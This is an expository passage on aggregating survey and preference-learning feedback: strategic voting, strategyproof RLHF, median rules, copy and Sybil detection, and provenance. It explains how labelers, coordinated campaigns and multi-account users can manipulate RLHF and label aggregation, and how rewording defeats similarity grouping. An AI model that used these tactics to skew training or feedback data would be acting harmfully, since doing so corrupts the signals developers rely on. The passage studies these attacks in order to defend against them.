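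Unlike a persuasive newsletter, a chatbot can fill in 1,000 surveys about what users want without changing what any of them wants. The results then record the model's guesses, which can be poor. Chapekis, Lau and colleagues at the Pew Research Center (2026) found in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that AI-generated respondents estimated public opinion badly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a chapter of the same report, describes how these respondents also exaggerated differences between groups and made some answers look nearly universal. A company that received such answers could mistake them for a consensus among its users.

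However, people who use AI do not always pass on its answers. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected AI users failed a simple comprehension question 33% of the time, compared with 9% for other participants, although every chatbot the researchers tried could answer it. The researchers suspect that some people used AI for the written answers and clicked through the multiple-choice questions carelessly. Those clicks would add noise to a count without pushing the answers toward a shared opinion.

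Other users edit what the model gives them. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (Lin, 2026) distinguishes full delegation to AI from partial mediation, in which a person is still involved in the answer. Kohli's correlations are for models that answer alone, so they do not show how dependent edited answers are. A user who corrects some of a chatbot's mistakes is like the student who checks Beth's answer before copying it, so the user's agreement adds some support.

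Sehgal and colleagues' records suggest that workers usually consulted ChatGPT about particular questions rather than for a whole study, but the researchers could not see whether workers changed its answers. Xu and Malkin found that suspected AI answers were more similar to one another in meaning than other participants' answers were, but answers can be similar without sharing errors. A company could measure shared errors directly by giving users drafts with known mistakes and recording which mistakes many of them leave in.

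## Whether users who answer strategically still give information

A user who passes on a chatbot's answer may not care what the company does with it. Other users care a great deal about what the company does and choose their answers to influence it. The person who said yes to every kind of correction, for example, did so because she expected the company to do less than users asked for.

How much a strategic answer reveals depends on what the user wants. She may share everyone else's goal and give an answer that differs from her own opinion only because she thinks this will help the group. Or she may want an outcome that others don't, and give whatever answer makes it more likely.

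### When everyone wants the correct answer

Austen-Smith and Banks (1996), in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, showed that people can have a reason to hide their opinions even when they share a goal. In their model, everyone wants the better of two options to win, yet it is not generally rational for everyone to vote sincerely. A vote matters only when the other votes are evenly split, so rational voters should consider what they could infer from such a split.

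The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a nine-member jury that decides by majority. One juror believes the defendant is guilty. Her vote changes the verdict only if the other eight are split 4 to 4, so she should vote as if they are. In that case, four competent colleagues think the defendant is innocent, which makes innocence more likely than she had thought.

This argument needs one more step, because four other colleagues agree with her. If impressions of guilt and innocence are equally reliable, the eight opinions cancel and she should go by her own evidence after all. She has a reason to vote against it only if one kind of impression is stronger evidence than the other. Say that a juror gets an impression of guilt with probability 0.8 if the defendant is guilty and 0.4 if he is innocent. An impression of guilt then doubles the odds of guilt, while an impression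 of innocence divides them by three (0.6/0.2). Starting from even odds, a 4–4 split and her own impression of guilt give

$$2 \times \frac{2^4}{3^4} = \frac{32}{81} \approx 0.4.$$

Based on her own evidence, the juror is 67% confident of guilt. But in the only situation where her vote affects the verdict, she should be 28% confident of guilt, so she should vote to acquit.

If all nine jurors reasoned this way, they would acquit every defendant, even one they all believed guilty, and their votes would reveal nothing. But the encyclopedia points out that a juror who reasons this way is assuming the other eight vote sincerely. Once she expects them to acquit regardless, she learns nothing from their votes and has no reason to depart from her own evidence.

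A more stable outcome lies between these extremes. It is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no juror can gain by being the only one to change how they vote. In this example, jurors with an impression of innocence always vote to acquit, and those with an impression of guilt vote to convict about 92% of the time. The jury is then right 87% of the time, compared with 86% if everyone votes sincerely. Strategic voting slightly improves the verdict here because it partly makes up for a voting rule that convicts too easily.

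Anyone interpreting the votes must still account for the strategy. A vote to convict still doubles the odds of guilt, but a vote to acquit now divides them by only 2.4, because it sometimes comes from a juror who thought the defendant was guilty.

### Unanimous verdicts

Strategic voting can do more damage under other rules. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed in 1998 that when jurors vote strategically, requiring a unanimous vote to convict can lead to more convictions of innocent people than majority rule does, even though unanimity seems to protect the innocent.

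In their model, a juror who doubts the defendant's guilt knows that her vote matters only if everyone else has voted to convict. That would be strong evidence against her own impression, so she is tempted to vote to convict too. In an example with 12 jurors, each forms the right impression 70% of the time and wants to convict whenever guilt is more likely than not. In equilibrium, jurors with an impression of innocence vote to convict 82% of the time, and the jury convicts 21% of innocent defendants and acquits 48% of guilty ones. If seven votes were enough to convict, sincere voting would be an equilibrium, and the jury would convict 4% of innocent defendants and acquit 12% of guilty ones.

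A larger jury would not solve the problem, since the share of innocent defendants convicted under unanimity approaches 23% as the jury grows. But the share depends heavily on the jurors' standard of proof. If the same 12 jurors wanted to be 90% sure before convicting, they would convict only about 0.5% of innocent defendants, though they would also acquit 86% of guilty ones.

### Three ways back to sincerity

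One remedy is to change the voting rule. If the nine-member jury needed six votes to convict instead of five, a juror's vote would matter only when the others were split 5 to 3 for conviction. Guilt would then be 70% likely if her impression was of guilt and 28% likely if it was of innocence. Each juror would therefore do best by voting sincerely, and the jury would be right 91% of the time instead of 86%. But whoever sets the threshold must know how reliable each kind of impression is. A company would face the same difficulty if its users tended to say yes to survey questions.

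*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) extends the model to let jurors talk before they vote or to allow a mistrial, and identifies general conditions under which sincere voting is an equilibrium. Under those conditions, requiring unanimity leads to fewer errors than any other rule. Discussion helps because jurors who share a standard of proof and reveal their impressions to one another will all want the same verdict, so none of them gains by misleading the others.

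This changes if jurors have different standards. In the 12-member example, seven impressions of guilt and five of innocence make guilt 84% likely. That would satisfy a juror who wants to be 60% sure but not one who wants to be 95% sure, so the stricter juror has a reason to hide an impression of guilt. *Consistency and Communication in Committees* (Deimen, Ketelaar and Le Quement, 2013) contrasts its results with Coughlan's 2000 impossibility result for committees with such differences. It changes the model to represent how consistent the members' information is. Members can then share everything honestly and vote sincerely in many cases where they might still disagree about the verdict.

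The voting rule may also affect whether people talk at all. In *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen 2002), Feddersen says that unanimity seems to promote discussion less than some people had thought.

In a large group, the chance of casting the deciding vote is tiny, which may be enough to make people answer honestly. If 1,000 other users each say yes with probability 0.6, they will tie about once in 29 billion surveys. A user who has no idea how the others will answer might consider every number of yeses equally likely, which makes the chance of a tie 1 in 1,001. Even then, if the better default is worth $20 to her, voting insincerely gains her at most two cents on average. A slight preference for honesty would outweigh that. The encyclopedia therefore suggests that strategic voting may be an artefact of models that assume people care only about the outcome.

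This argument changes somewhat for preference learning, where a user's answer affects the result even if it doesn't break a tie. If 900 of 1,000 users prefer the answer with the correction, one of them switching to the other answer lowers the fitted score gap by about 0.011. Her influence is certain but very small. An ordinary user may still have more reason to answer honestly than strategically, but a user who supplies a large share of the comparisons and cares about the result probably does not.

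### When users want different outcomes

The example of the three defaults shows how users can answer strategically when their interests conflict. Sixty users rank the defaults A, B, C and forty rank them B, C, A. B wins the Borda count, which awards points by rank. The sixty can do better by pretending that B is their last choice.

| Default | Everyone is honest | The 60 report A, C, B | The 40 also switch, to C, B, A |
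|---|---|---|---|
| A: every mistake | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| B: serious mistakes only | 140 | 80 | 40 |
| C: none | 40 | 100 | 140 |

Preference learning can be open to the same trick, since with ample data it ranks options by their Borda scores. The 60 would choose answers with no corrections (C) over answers that correct only serious mistakes (B). The company would then see 60% of users prefer C to B, although all 100 prefer B to C. The 60 users' answers would still be informative about their first choice, so the company's data on A would be accurate, but they would be badly misleading about the alternatives.

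The last column shows how this can backfire. The 40 like A least, so they can respond by pretending that C is their favourite. C then wins, although everyone prefers B to C. The 60 could have avoided this by coordinating so that only 21 of them lied. A would then beat B by 120 points to 119, and the 40 could not change the winner whatever they reported. If more than 40 of the 60 lie, the other group can make C win.

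A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by answering untruthfully. A majority vote between two options is strategyproof, because a vote for the option someone likes less can only help that option. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved a theorem about methods that pick one winner from everyone's rankings, where at least three options can win and people may rank them in any order. Any such method that is strategyproof must be a dictatorship, meaning that it always picks the same person's favourite.

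Under the theorem, developers who want a guarantee against all lies that benefit the people who tell them must limit the preferences people can have, let chance play a part, or accept a dictator. But the theorem does not show that such lies are common or easy to find. In the Borda example, no single user can change the winner, and a group that wants to change it must know roughly how everyone else will answer.

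### One strategic labeler

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to RLHF. In its setting, several labelers each compare pairs of answers that the developers chose in advance. Each labeler scores an answer by a weighted sum of its known features, such as how many mistakes it corrects and how brief it is, using her own weights. Her choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, but she may choose as if she had different weights. She cares about how the assistant behaves after training, while the developers want to maximize welfare, which they measure as the average score across labelers.

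In one of the paper's examples, one labeler cares only about corrections and another only about brevity. The assistant can give balanced answers, which score ½ on each feature, or corrections-heavy answers, which score ¾ on corrections and 0 on brevity. Balanced answers have the higher total, so a method that maximises welfare chooses them. But the first labeler can pretend to dislike brevity as much as the second likes it. Their weights on brevity then cancel, the method chooses the corrections-heavy answers, and the first labeler gets ¾ instead of ½. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a method designed to protect the worst-off labeler can be manipulated too, because a labeler can pretend to be worse off than she is.

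Their proof shows that the damage can be almost total for Pessimistic Social Welfare, a method that Huiying Zhong and colleagues proposed in 2024. The method estimates each labeler's weights and maximises a cautious estimate of everyone's welfare. In a ten-labeler version of the construction, nine give corrections a weight of 1 and care about nothing else. The tenth gives brevity a weight of 1, and nobody cares whether answers end with a proverb.

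| | Corrections | Brevity | Proverb | True total | Total after the lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.9999 | 0 | 0 | 8.9991 | 8.9991 |
| Answer B | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99995 | 0.01 | 8.9996 |

The tenth labeler answers as if she cared only about proverbs and gave them a weight of 9. The method now prefers B by a tiny margin, so she gains 0.01 and the other nine lose everything. A cautious estimate doesn't help, because with enough data the method estimates her false weights very accurately.

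The Bradley-Terry model infers the strength of a user's preference from how consistently she chooses one answer over another, so she can exaggerate just by choosing more consistently than she naturally would. Under the model, a user whose scores for two answers differ by 1 chooses the higher-scored one 73% of the time. If the scores differ by 9, she chooses it 99.99% of the time.

Developers could stop this trick by rescaling all labelers' weights to the same overall size, since nine honest labelers would then outweigh one. But even after rescaling, the preferred answers of the labeler who pretended to dislike brevity would still win, by 0.53 to 0.50.

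### What a complete guarantee costs

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that with k labelers, no strategyproof RLHF method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible welfare, however much data it has.

This limit on strategyproof methods follows from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem if each possible behaviour of the assistant is treated as an option that labelers could rank in any order. A strategyproof method must then either always choose one particular labeler's favourite or choose between only two fixed options. Suppose it always chooses the favourite of the first of ten labelers. That behaviour may be worth 1 to her and almost nothing to the others, while her second choice is worth nearly 1 to all ten. The method then achieves a total of about 1 when nearly 10 was possible. A method restricted to two options can do even worse, because both might be nearly worthless to everyone.

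Choosing a labeler at random doesn't avoid the problem. If each of the ten labelers values a different favourite at 1, the same second choice at nearly 1, and everything else at about 0, any one labeler's favourite is worth only about 1 in total, while the shared second choice is worth nearly 10.

This is a worst case, and a strategyproof method can do much better when labelers mostly agree. The proof also assumes that labelers can rank behaviours in any order. When preferences are more restricted, a method can be strategyproof without letting one person decide the outcome.

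### Ten numbers and a median

Suppose ten users say how many words a correction should have. Each has an ideal length and is less satisfied the further the result is from it. Their honest answers are

10, 30, 40, 45, 50, 55, 60, 60, 70, 80.

The mean is 50. The median is usually the average of the two middle numbers, but averaging would let the user who wants 55 words gain a little by reporting 60. Taking the lower of the two prevents this and gives a median of 50.

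| Reports | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 50 | 50 |
| The user who wants 80 reports 380 | 80 | 50 |
| The six users with the highest answers all report 200 | 132.5 | 200 |
| The user who wants 80 reports 80 from ten accounts | 64 | 80 |

The user who wants 80 words can make the mean exactly 80 by reporting 380. She can't raise the median, because her answer is already above it and how far above makes no difference. Reporting a number below 50 would lower the median to that number or to 45, whichever is higher, and leave her worse off. The same reasoning applies to every other user, so this median is strategyproof. Hervé Moulin published work on such rules in 1980. The median's strategyproofness does not contradict the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, because the theorem assumes that users can rank the options in any order. Here, someone who wants 80 words would never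 prefer 10 words to 50.

A coordinated majority can set the median to any value. In the table, at least one of the six must act against her own wishes, because the user who wants 50 words already had that length. A campaign might persuade or pay her to do so. If all six really wanted 200 words, they would get it by answering honestly.

A person with many accounts can change the result without anyone's cooperation and without exaggerating. If the last user in the table reports her true wish ten times, she outnumbers the other nine and gets exactly 80. Five accounts would be enough to raise the median to 60. Repeating an honest answer moves the median further than the mean here, so a company that switched to medians to stop exaggeration would still have to make sure each person answered only once.

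Medians can also help a group find the right answer. The encyclopedia describes a 2021 theorem by Morreau about people who grade something on an ordered scale, such as the accuracy of an answer. The theorem assumes that their grades are independent given the truth and equally distributed. The median grade then almost certainly becomes correct as the group grows, provided that the gap between the chances of grading too high and too low is smaller than the chance of grading correctly. For example, the median works if 20% of graders are exactly right, 45% grade too high and 35% grade too low. But if one in ten graders instead always gave the top grade to promote a product, more than half of the grades would be too high, and so would the median.

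### A median of cautious estimates

Kleine Buening and colleagues use a median to make RLHF approximately strategyproof. Their algorithm uses each labeler's own comparisons to estimate a range of feature weights that fit her choices reasonably well. For every combination of weights within those ranges, it takes the median weight for each feature across labelers. It then finds the lowest score that any of these sets of medians would give each possible behaviour of the assistant, and picks the behaviour whose lowest score is highest.

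Labelers can't gain by lying when the algorithm knows everyone's reported weights exactly. The assistant makes as many corrections as it can if the median weight on corrections is positive, and as few as it can if the median is negative. A labeler who wants more corrections already gets what she wants if the median is positive. If it is negative, she can't make it positive by reporting a larger positive weight, just as the user who wanted 80 words could not raise the median length. In practice, the algorithm has to estimate weights from a limited number of choices, and errors can change the sign of a median, so labelers may sometimes gain by lying.

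The guarantee requires that labelers' scores be weighted sums of known features and that the assistant be able to adjust each feature without affecting the others. The second condition is a strong assumption, because a correction usually makes an answer longer, and it rules out the conflict between corrections and brevity in the two-labeler example. The comparisons must also provide information about every behaviour that a lie might produce, whereas the usual guarantees for learning from existing data only require information about the best behaviour.

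With d features, k labelers and n comparisons from each, the results are roughly

$$\text{gain from lying} \lesssim \kappa\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}, \qquad \text{welfare lost} \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + \kappa^{*}k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

Here κ is smaller when the comparisons are more informative about all behaviours, and κ* is smaller when they are more informative about the best behaviour. Four times as many comparisons per labeler would halve the possible gain from lying. But because of the factor k in the last term, a company that recruits ten times as many labelers needs 100 times as many comparisons from each to keep that term the same.

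The second result also assumes that the median weight approaches the average weight as labelers are added. This is true if preferences are spread symmetrically, but not in general. In the example of the college assistant, 80 of every 100 users lost one unit each from hearing about the grant, and the other 20 gained 20 units each. The average effect is a gain of 3.2, but the median is a loss of 1 however many users the company asks. Using the median limits the effect of exaggeration because it doesn't reflect how strongly people feel, but this also leaves out strong feelings that are sincere.

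Developers who can't prove that a method is strategyproof might test it by searching for the most profitable lie. An and Du describe this approach in research on auctions run by neural networks. They warn that a weak search can make a method look safe by missing a profitable lie that a better search would find.

### When ordinary RLHF is nearly strategyproof

In August 2026, Wojtowicz and colleagues identified a case in which ordinary RLHF approaches a strategyproof rule as people become perfectly consistent, always choosing the answer they prefer however small the difference. Preferences must again be weighted sums of known features, and the assistant must face the same mix of questions in use as in training. If each labeler also supplies the same share of the labels on every question, that rule has the same average effect on everyone as a random dictatorship, which picks a labeler at random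 for each question and follows her choice.

This differs from the Borda example, where perfectly consistent users could still gain by lying, because the developers use the scores differently. There, they adopt the option with the highest score. In the model of Wojtowicz and colleagues, the assistant chooses between two answers at random, with the probabilities that the fitted scores imply. The table applies this to the 60 and 40 users, with each pair of defaults equally common.

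| How often the assistant picks | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 40% | 47% | 13% |
| The 60 report A, C, B | 40% | 27% | 33% |

The lie only replaces B with C, which the 60 like less, and leaves A as common as before. A company that randomises in this way removes the reason for this lie, but its assistant will sometimes give answers that most users dislike.

Real people are less consistent, which lets them gain by exaggerating their preferences. If a labeler slightly prefers one answer, scoring it 0.5 higher than the other, her honest choices favour it 62% of the time. If she acts as if the difference were 5, she chooses it 99% of the time. As one of 100 equally weighted labelers, she raises its overall share of choices by about 0.4 percentage points. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a labeler can always gain by exaggerating further, so no amount of exaggeration is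 optimal. However, the gap between ordinary RLHF and the strategyproof rule shrinks exponentially as honest labelers become more decisive, at a rate that depends on the questions on which they are least sure.

If everyone exaggerates as much as possible, each user always chooses the answer she really prefers, so the company still learns which answer that is, but not how strongly she prefers it. The strength of preferences can be important. A random dictatorship can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible welfare when a small group cares strongly about something and most others weakly want the opposite, as with the college grant.

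Wojtowicz and colleagues found that this loss was limited in four sets of real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and answers from language models. The loss was smaller where majorities were larger. But some of the 2,387 people who compared language models' answers were worse off under the strategyproof rule than if the model had chosen at random.

The guarantee also assumes that each labeler is a different person. A random dictatorship that picks among accounts gives someone with ten accounts ten chances of being picked. If nine other people have one account each, she decides 53% of the questions, even if she answers them all honestly.

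## Whether a system can tell copying from independent agreement

A company has to recognise copied answers or extra accounts before it can discount them, and usually it has only the answers. Bara proves that the answers alone are not always enough to identify them.

Suppose two users both say yes to a yes-or-no question. Each is right with probability 0.7, and yes and no were equally likely beforehand. If one user copied the other, the second yes adds nothing and the company should be 70% confident in yes. If they judged independently, it should be more confident:

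$$\frac{0.7^2}{0.7^2 + 0.3^2} = \frac{0.49}{0.58} \approx 0.845.$$

The company sees the same two yeses in both cases, so any fixed rule for turning answers into confidence must give the same number in both. The correct figures are 0.145 apart, which means that whatever number the rule gives, it is off by at least half of that, about 0.072, in one of the cases. For users with a competence of p, the unavoidable error is

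$$\frac{p(1-p)(2p-1)}{2\,[p^2 + (1-p)^2]}.$$

Choosing the number at random doesn't help, because the same limit then applies to the average error. The proof also assumes that the company knows how competent the users are, which it usually doesn't.

A company can still give a sensible answer if it knows how common copying is. If half of all such pairs are copies, it should be about 75% confident after two yeses. That figure is right on average over many pairs, but too high for every copied pair and too low for every independent one. Copying also makes a bigger difference as the number of users grows. Ten matching answers justify odds of 2.3 to 1 if nine are copies, and about 4,800 to 1 if all are independent.

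The proof covers a single question, and answers to many questions give more evidence about copying. Two independent users with a competence of 0.7 agree on 58% of yes-or-no questions, so the chance that they agree on 20 in a row is about 1 in 54,000. But a perfect match doesn't prove that one copied the other. They may have learned from the same textbook, or the questions may include some that nearly everyone gets right and others that nearly everyone gets wrong.

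### Similar wording and common origin

When users write out their answers, a company might try to group the ones that sound alike. Bara tested this in a study that made more than 20,000 calls to a language model. It used the same invented company memos that had shown how overlooking a shared source makes an analyst overconfident. With 16 reports, nominal 95% ranges contained the true value 40% of the time when all the reports came from one memo, and 93% of the time when each came from its own.

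Bara tested grouping by wording on 200 invented companies. Each company had four reports, based on either one memo or four. A program replaced the explanation in each report with a stock text, without changing the estimate. In some sets the four explanations were worded similarly, and in others they used different vocabulary. A standard method then grouped the reports by how similar their explanations were.

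Changing the wording altered the average number of groups by 1.43. Changing the number of memos from one to four altered it by 0.04, a difference indistinguishable from chance. When separate memos had similar explanations, the method wrongly merged 62% of the pairs. When a single memo had differently worded explanations, it wrongly separated 85% of them. Making the method stricter or more lenient reduced one kind of error only by increasing the other.

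The test was deliberately artificial, since the stock explanations contained nothing specific to the memo behind each report, whereas real copies often keep a distinctive phrase or an odd detail. Bara also used one small model and one kind of synthetic document, so the percentages may not carry over to user feedback. But rewording is now easy, so anyone who wants one message to look like many can do what Bara's program did.

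### Learning whom to trust from agreement

Many systems that combine labels estimate how reliable each person is and give reliable people more weight. The Dawid-Skene method, published in 1979, does this without an answer key. One way to run it is to start with the majority's answers, score each person by how often they agree with those answers, recount the votes with more weight for people who scored well, and repeat until the answers stop changing. The method assumes that people's answers are independent given the truth, as *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) explains.

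A small bloc can exploit that assumption. Suppose four users judge independently and are each right 70% of the time, while three campaign accounts always agree with one another and are right half the time.

| After the first round | Campaign account | Independent user |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the majority | 88% | 62% |
| Weight of one vote | 1.95 | 0.51 |
| Combined weight of the group | 5.9 | 2.0 |

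The campaign wins a vote if even one of the four users agrees with it, so its accounts match the majority more often than anyone else. From the second round on, they outvote the four users even when all four disagree with them. The method ends up treating the campaign as infallible and is right 50% of the time. A simple majority of all seven would be right 62% of the time, and a majority of the four users alone 78%, with ties broken at random.

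Honest raters who make the same errors cause a milder version of the problem. On one of Kohli's tasks, for example, the method did slightly worse than a simple majority vote.

A related method can reverse the labels of a consistently wrong annotator by giving them negative trust. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) models the probability that annotator k prefers one behaviour to another as σ(αₖ × ΔR), where ΔR is the difference between the behaviours' scores and αₖ is the trust in that annotator. Changing the sign of every score and every trust value leaves the products, and therefore the predictions, the same, so the labels cannot show which annotators are reliable and which are working against the goal. The method starts by trusting everyone equally, which lets the larger side decide. In simulations, it learned the right scores in all 200 runs with three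 reliable annotators and one adversary, but in none of the runs with one reliable annotator and three adversaries.

Some methods estimate the dependence between raters as well as their accuracy. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that estimating dependence can make an enormous difference. Suppose AI judges vote on yes-or-no items. When the right answer is yes, 90% vote yes on four-fifths of the items and 90% vote no on the rest. When the right answer is no, 60% vote no. Each judge is right more often than not. A method that assumes independence treats a 90% vote for no as overwhelming evidence for no, so it gets a fifth of the yes items wrong however many judges vote. A method that has learned the pattern treats a 90% vote either way as evidence for yes.

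In another test, six language models judged relevance, toxicity and summaries. Modelling the dependence between them raised accuracy by seven or eight percentage points over a weighted majority, without using correct answers to fit the model. Each model labelled at least a thousand items, and six models form only 15 pairs. A thousand users would form nearly half a million pairs, most of which will have few or no questions in common.

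A low average correlation can also be misleading. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, altered the answer key for 2,000 comparisons so that judges with a common bias were wrong together on a fifth of them. The majority vote became less reliable, yet the average correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07. Under the usual formula, the effective number of independent judges among the ten rose from 3.4 to 6.0. The biased judges probably now disagreed more with the others, which offset their agreement with each other.

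Both problems become easier with some information from outside the votes. In this experiment, Hossain and colleagues got better results by favouring items whose majority included many judges from outside the biased group. They suggest using about 100 trusted examples to choose how to combine the votes, but this produced only small, inconsistent gains. On each of eight factual datasets, the procedure selected simple majority voting.

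Cai and Li get their outside information by showing users answers from two models, one of which is known to be better. If attentive people prefer the better model's answer with probability μ, a user whose attentiveness is η picks it with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

Here μ is the probability that a fully attentive user picks a particular answer from a pair. A user who picks that answer 60% of the time is fully attentive if μ is 0.6, but mostly guessing, with an attentiveness of 0.2, if μ is 1. The company therefore needs to know μ, which Cai and Li suggest estimating from a few dozen comparisons labelled by engineers or language experts. This method detects users who click carelessly, but not a campaign whose members answer attentively.

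### Shared mistakes

Teachers who suspect cheating on a multiple-choice test look for identical wrong answers. Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues (2009), in *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, proposed using the same clue to find websites that copy from one another. Two accurate, independent sources will share many correct answers but should rarely make the same mistake.

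Suppose two sources are each right 80% of the time, and either they work independently or one copies everything from the other. Suppose also that when a question has ten wrong answers, a source that gets it wrong is equally likely to pick any of them.

| What the sources share | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies | Likelihood ratio for copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
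| A wrong answer, out of ten | 0.004 | 0.20 | 50 |
| The wrong answer to a yes-or-no question | 0.04 | 0.20 | 5 |

Three shared mistakes multiply the odds of copying by 125,000 when each question has ten wrong answers, but by only 125 when the questions are yes-or-no, because each then has only one wrong answer. Mistakes that everybody is prone to make are even weaker evidence of copying.

Berti-Equille and colleagues also suggest a way to tell who copied from whom. If a source is much more accurate on the entries it shares with another source than on its other entries, it probably copied the shared ones. In a preliminary analysis of listings from 876 online bookshops, they found 471 pairs of shops that were very likely to be dependent.

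A system can use shared mistakes to detect copying only if it knows the right answers, but the purpose of detecting copying is to find those answers. Most methods therefore alternate between estimating copying from the current answers and using that estimate to revise the answers, a process described in *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015). *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2014) reports that an early method of this kind, published by Dong and colleagues in 2009, begins with a majority vote.

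Starting from the majority's answers can work badly. In an example from Berti-Equille and colleagues, five websites list where five researchers work. One site is right about all five, another about three, and a third about two. The other two copied the third site, one exactly and one with a change. The majority's answers therefore match the copied site's and are wrong about three researchers. Measured against those answers, the copied site and its exact copy have no mistakes, while the two most accurate sites appear to share two. A method that starts this way will treat the two most accurate sites as the likely copiers, and later rounds have to correct the error.

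Copying can also be partial or indirect. *Data Fusion* (2015) warns that a copier may take only a small part of another source's data, so the two can look different overall. Several sites may also copy a site that the system never sees. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* notes that some systems use records of who follows and reposts whom on Twitter instead of guessing, though these records do not show what people read elsewhere.

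### Predicting other people's answers

A company can also ask users to predict others' answers. In 2017, Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted, which they called the surprisingly popular answer.

Suppose that 700 of 1,000 users say "yes" because of an article, and the other 300 say "no" because they know that the article misreported its evidence. The first group predicts that 85% of users will say "yes". The second group has seen how widely the article spread, so it predicts 75%. The average prediction is 82%, but only 70% say "yes". "No" is therefore the surprisingly popular answer, with 30% support against a predicted 18%.

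In this case the method corrects a shared error that a larger crowd would have repeated. It works because some users know both that the article is wrong and that most people believe it. If the article has misled everyone, the predictions can't reveal the error.

A campaign can also supply false predictions. Suppose 250 extra accounts say yes and predict that nobody else will. Support for yes rises to 76%, and the average prediction falls to about 66%, so yes becomes surprisingly popular. Using the median prediction would prevent this, because the median stays at 85%, but a campaign with more accounts could move the median too. Balasubramanian and colleagues point out that a recent version of the method for combining language models' answers still assumes that the answers are independent given the truth.

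Other forms of peer prediction try to reward honesty where nobody can check the truth, by paying people according to how much their answers reveal about other people's answers. Bara observes that two reports in one such scheme, proposed by Kong and Schoenebeck in 2019, may be correlated because both reflect the facts or because one derives from the other. A scheme that can't tell the difference may pay people for copying.

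### Limiting what near-duplicates can gain

A system may not need to decide which messages are copies if it limits the combined weight of similar messages. Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, develop weights that do this for online news feeds, where a campaign might post many versions of one claim.

Their method needs a measure of distance between posts. It links all posts closer together than some threshold and puts posts with exactly the same links into one class. Each class gets an equal share of the total weight, split equally among its posts. The method averages the results over many thresholds so that a tiny change in a post cannot suddenly change its weight. For example, if a feed has five unrelated posts and a campaign adds 20 exact copies of one of them, that post and its copies make up 84% of the feed but get only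 20% of the weight.

Berriaud and colleagues prove a limit on the weight that near-copies can gain, however many there are. To get more, a campaign has to write messages that the distance measure treats as different. In Bara's experiment, new vocabulary was enough to make reports on the same memo look different, so the protection depends on how well the measure recognizes copies.

The weights also penalise genuine agreement. When Berriaud and colleagues simulated a feed that included six similar posts from independent users, the method reduced the weight of those posts as well as the campaign's. They accept that this is unavoidable when the distance measure cannot distinguish coordinated posts from sincere ones. A yes-or-no survey is the extreme case, since every yes is identical. If the company measured distance between answers, 900 yeses and 100 noes would count as one yes and one no. The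 company would have to compare the accounts' behaviour instead, such as which links they share and when they post.

Researchers also use "clone" for duplicate answer options, which are a separate problem from duplicate users. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) gives less weight to answers that closely resemble others, so that duplicate options don't distort a reward model's scores. This weighting would not reduce the influence of the campaign's 850 accounts, because they all compare the same two answers and add no new options. Checking that every user is a real person also does not stop a language model from producing ten paraphrases of one answer.

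Even for answer options, exact duplicates are easier to handle than near duplicates. Several well-known voting rules ignore perfect clones, meaning options that every voter ranks next to each other. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) shows that with four or more options, none of the three main rules of this type is guaranteed to ignore near clones. In real votes, though, the closer two options were to being perfect clones, the less likely removing one of them was to change the outcome.

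### Checking who is answering

Sybil accounts are the only form of dependence that a company can remove without examining anybody's answers. John Douceur, who first described the Sybil attack in 2002, argued that one participant can always present itself as many unless an authority vouches for identities.

*Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar, 2026) tested such an authority in a simulation of ten hospitals. The hospitals jointly trained a model to predict deaths in hospital. Each trained the model on its own patient records and sent only the resulting model changes to a central program, which combined them. An attacker could register fake hospitals and send harmful changes from them.

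Defences that examined only the changes had limits. Methods that discount outliers, such as taking the median of each proposed change, worked while the fakes were a minority, but all of them failed once half of the participants were fakes trained on real records with the outcomes reversed. A method that looked for participants whose changes were suspiciously similar caught identical fakes but missed ones that varied their changes slightly. The system rejected every fake when it accepted changes only from hospitals with a credential from a trusted issuer, and it performed as if there had been no attack, even when fakes made up 60% of the participants.

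The credentials did not stop real hospitals from reversing the outcomes in their own records. Tertulino and colleagues had to combine the credentials with the median to withstand both this attack and fake accounts. The median still works only if most credentialed hospitals are honest, but an attacker can no longer create a majority by opening accounts.

Hospitals already have licences, so an issuer knows which ones exist. Users of an assistant often have good reasons to remain anonymous, and a strict check would exclude some of them. The check's usefulness also depends on what the company wants to learn. If one person runs the campaign's 850 accounts, the check correctly reduces them to one answer, whether the question is about facts or about what users want. If 850 real members follow the campaign's instructions, they all pass. The company may then have 850 people who want the same thing,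 but on a question of fact it may still have only the campaign's opinion.

### Recording where answers came from

The direct way to find a shared source is to record each report's provenance, meaning where it came from and what it was derived from. A company could ask users which articles they relied on, or an AI system that sends one document to several models could attach the document's identifier to every reply.

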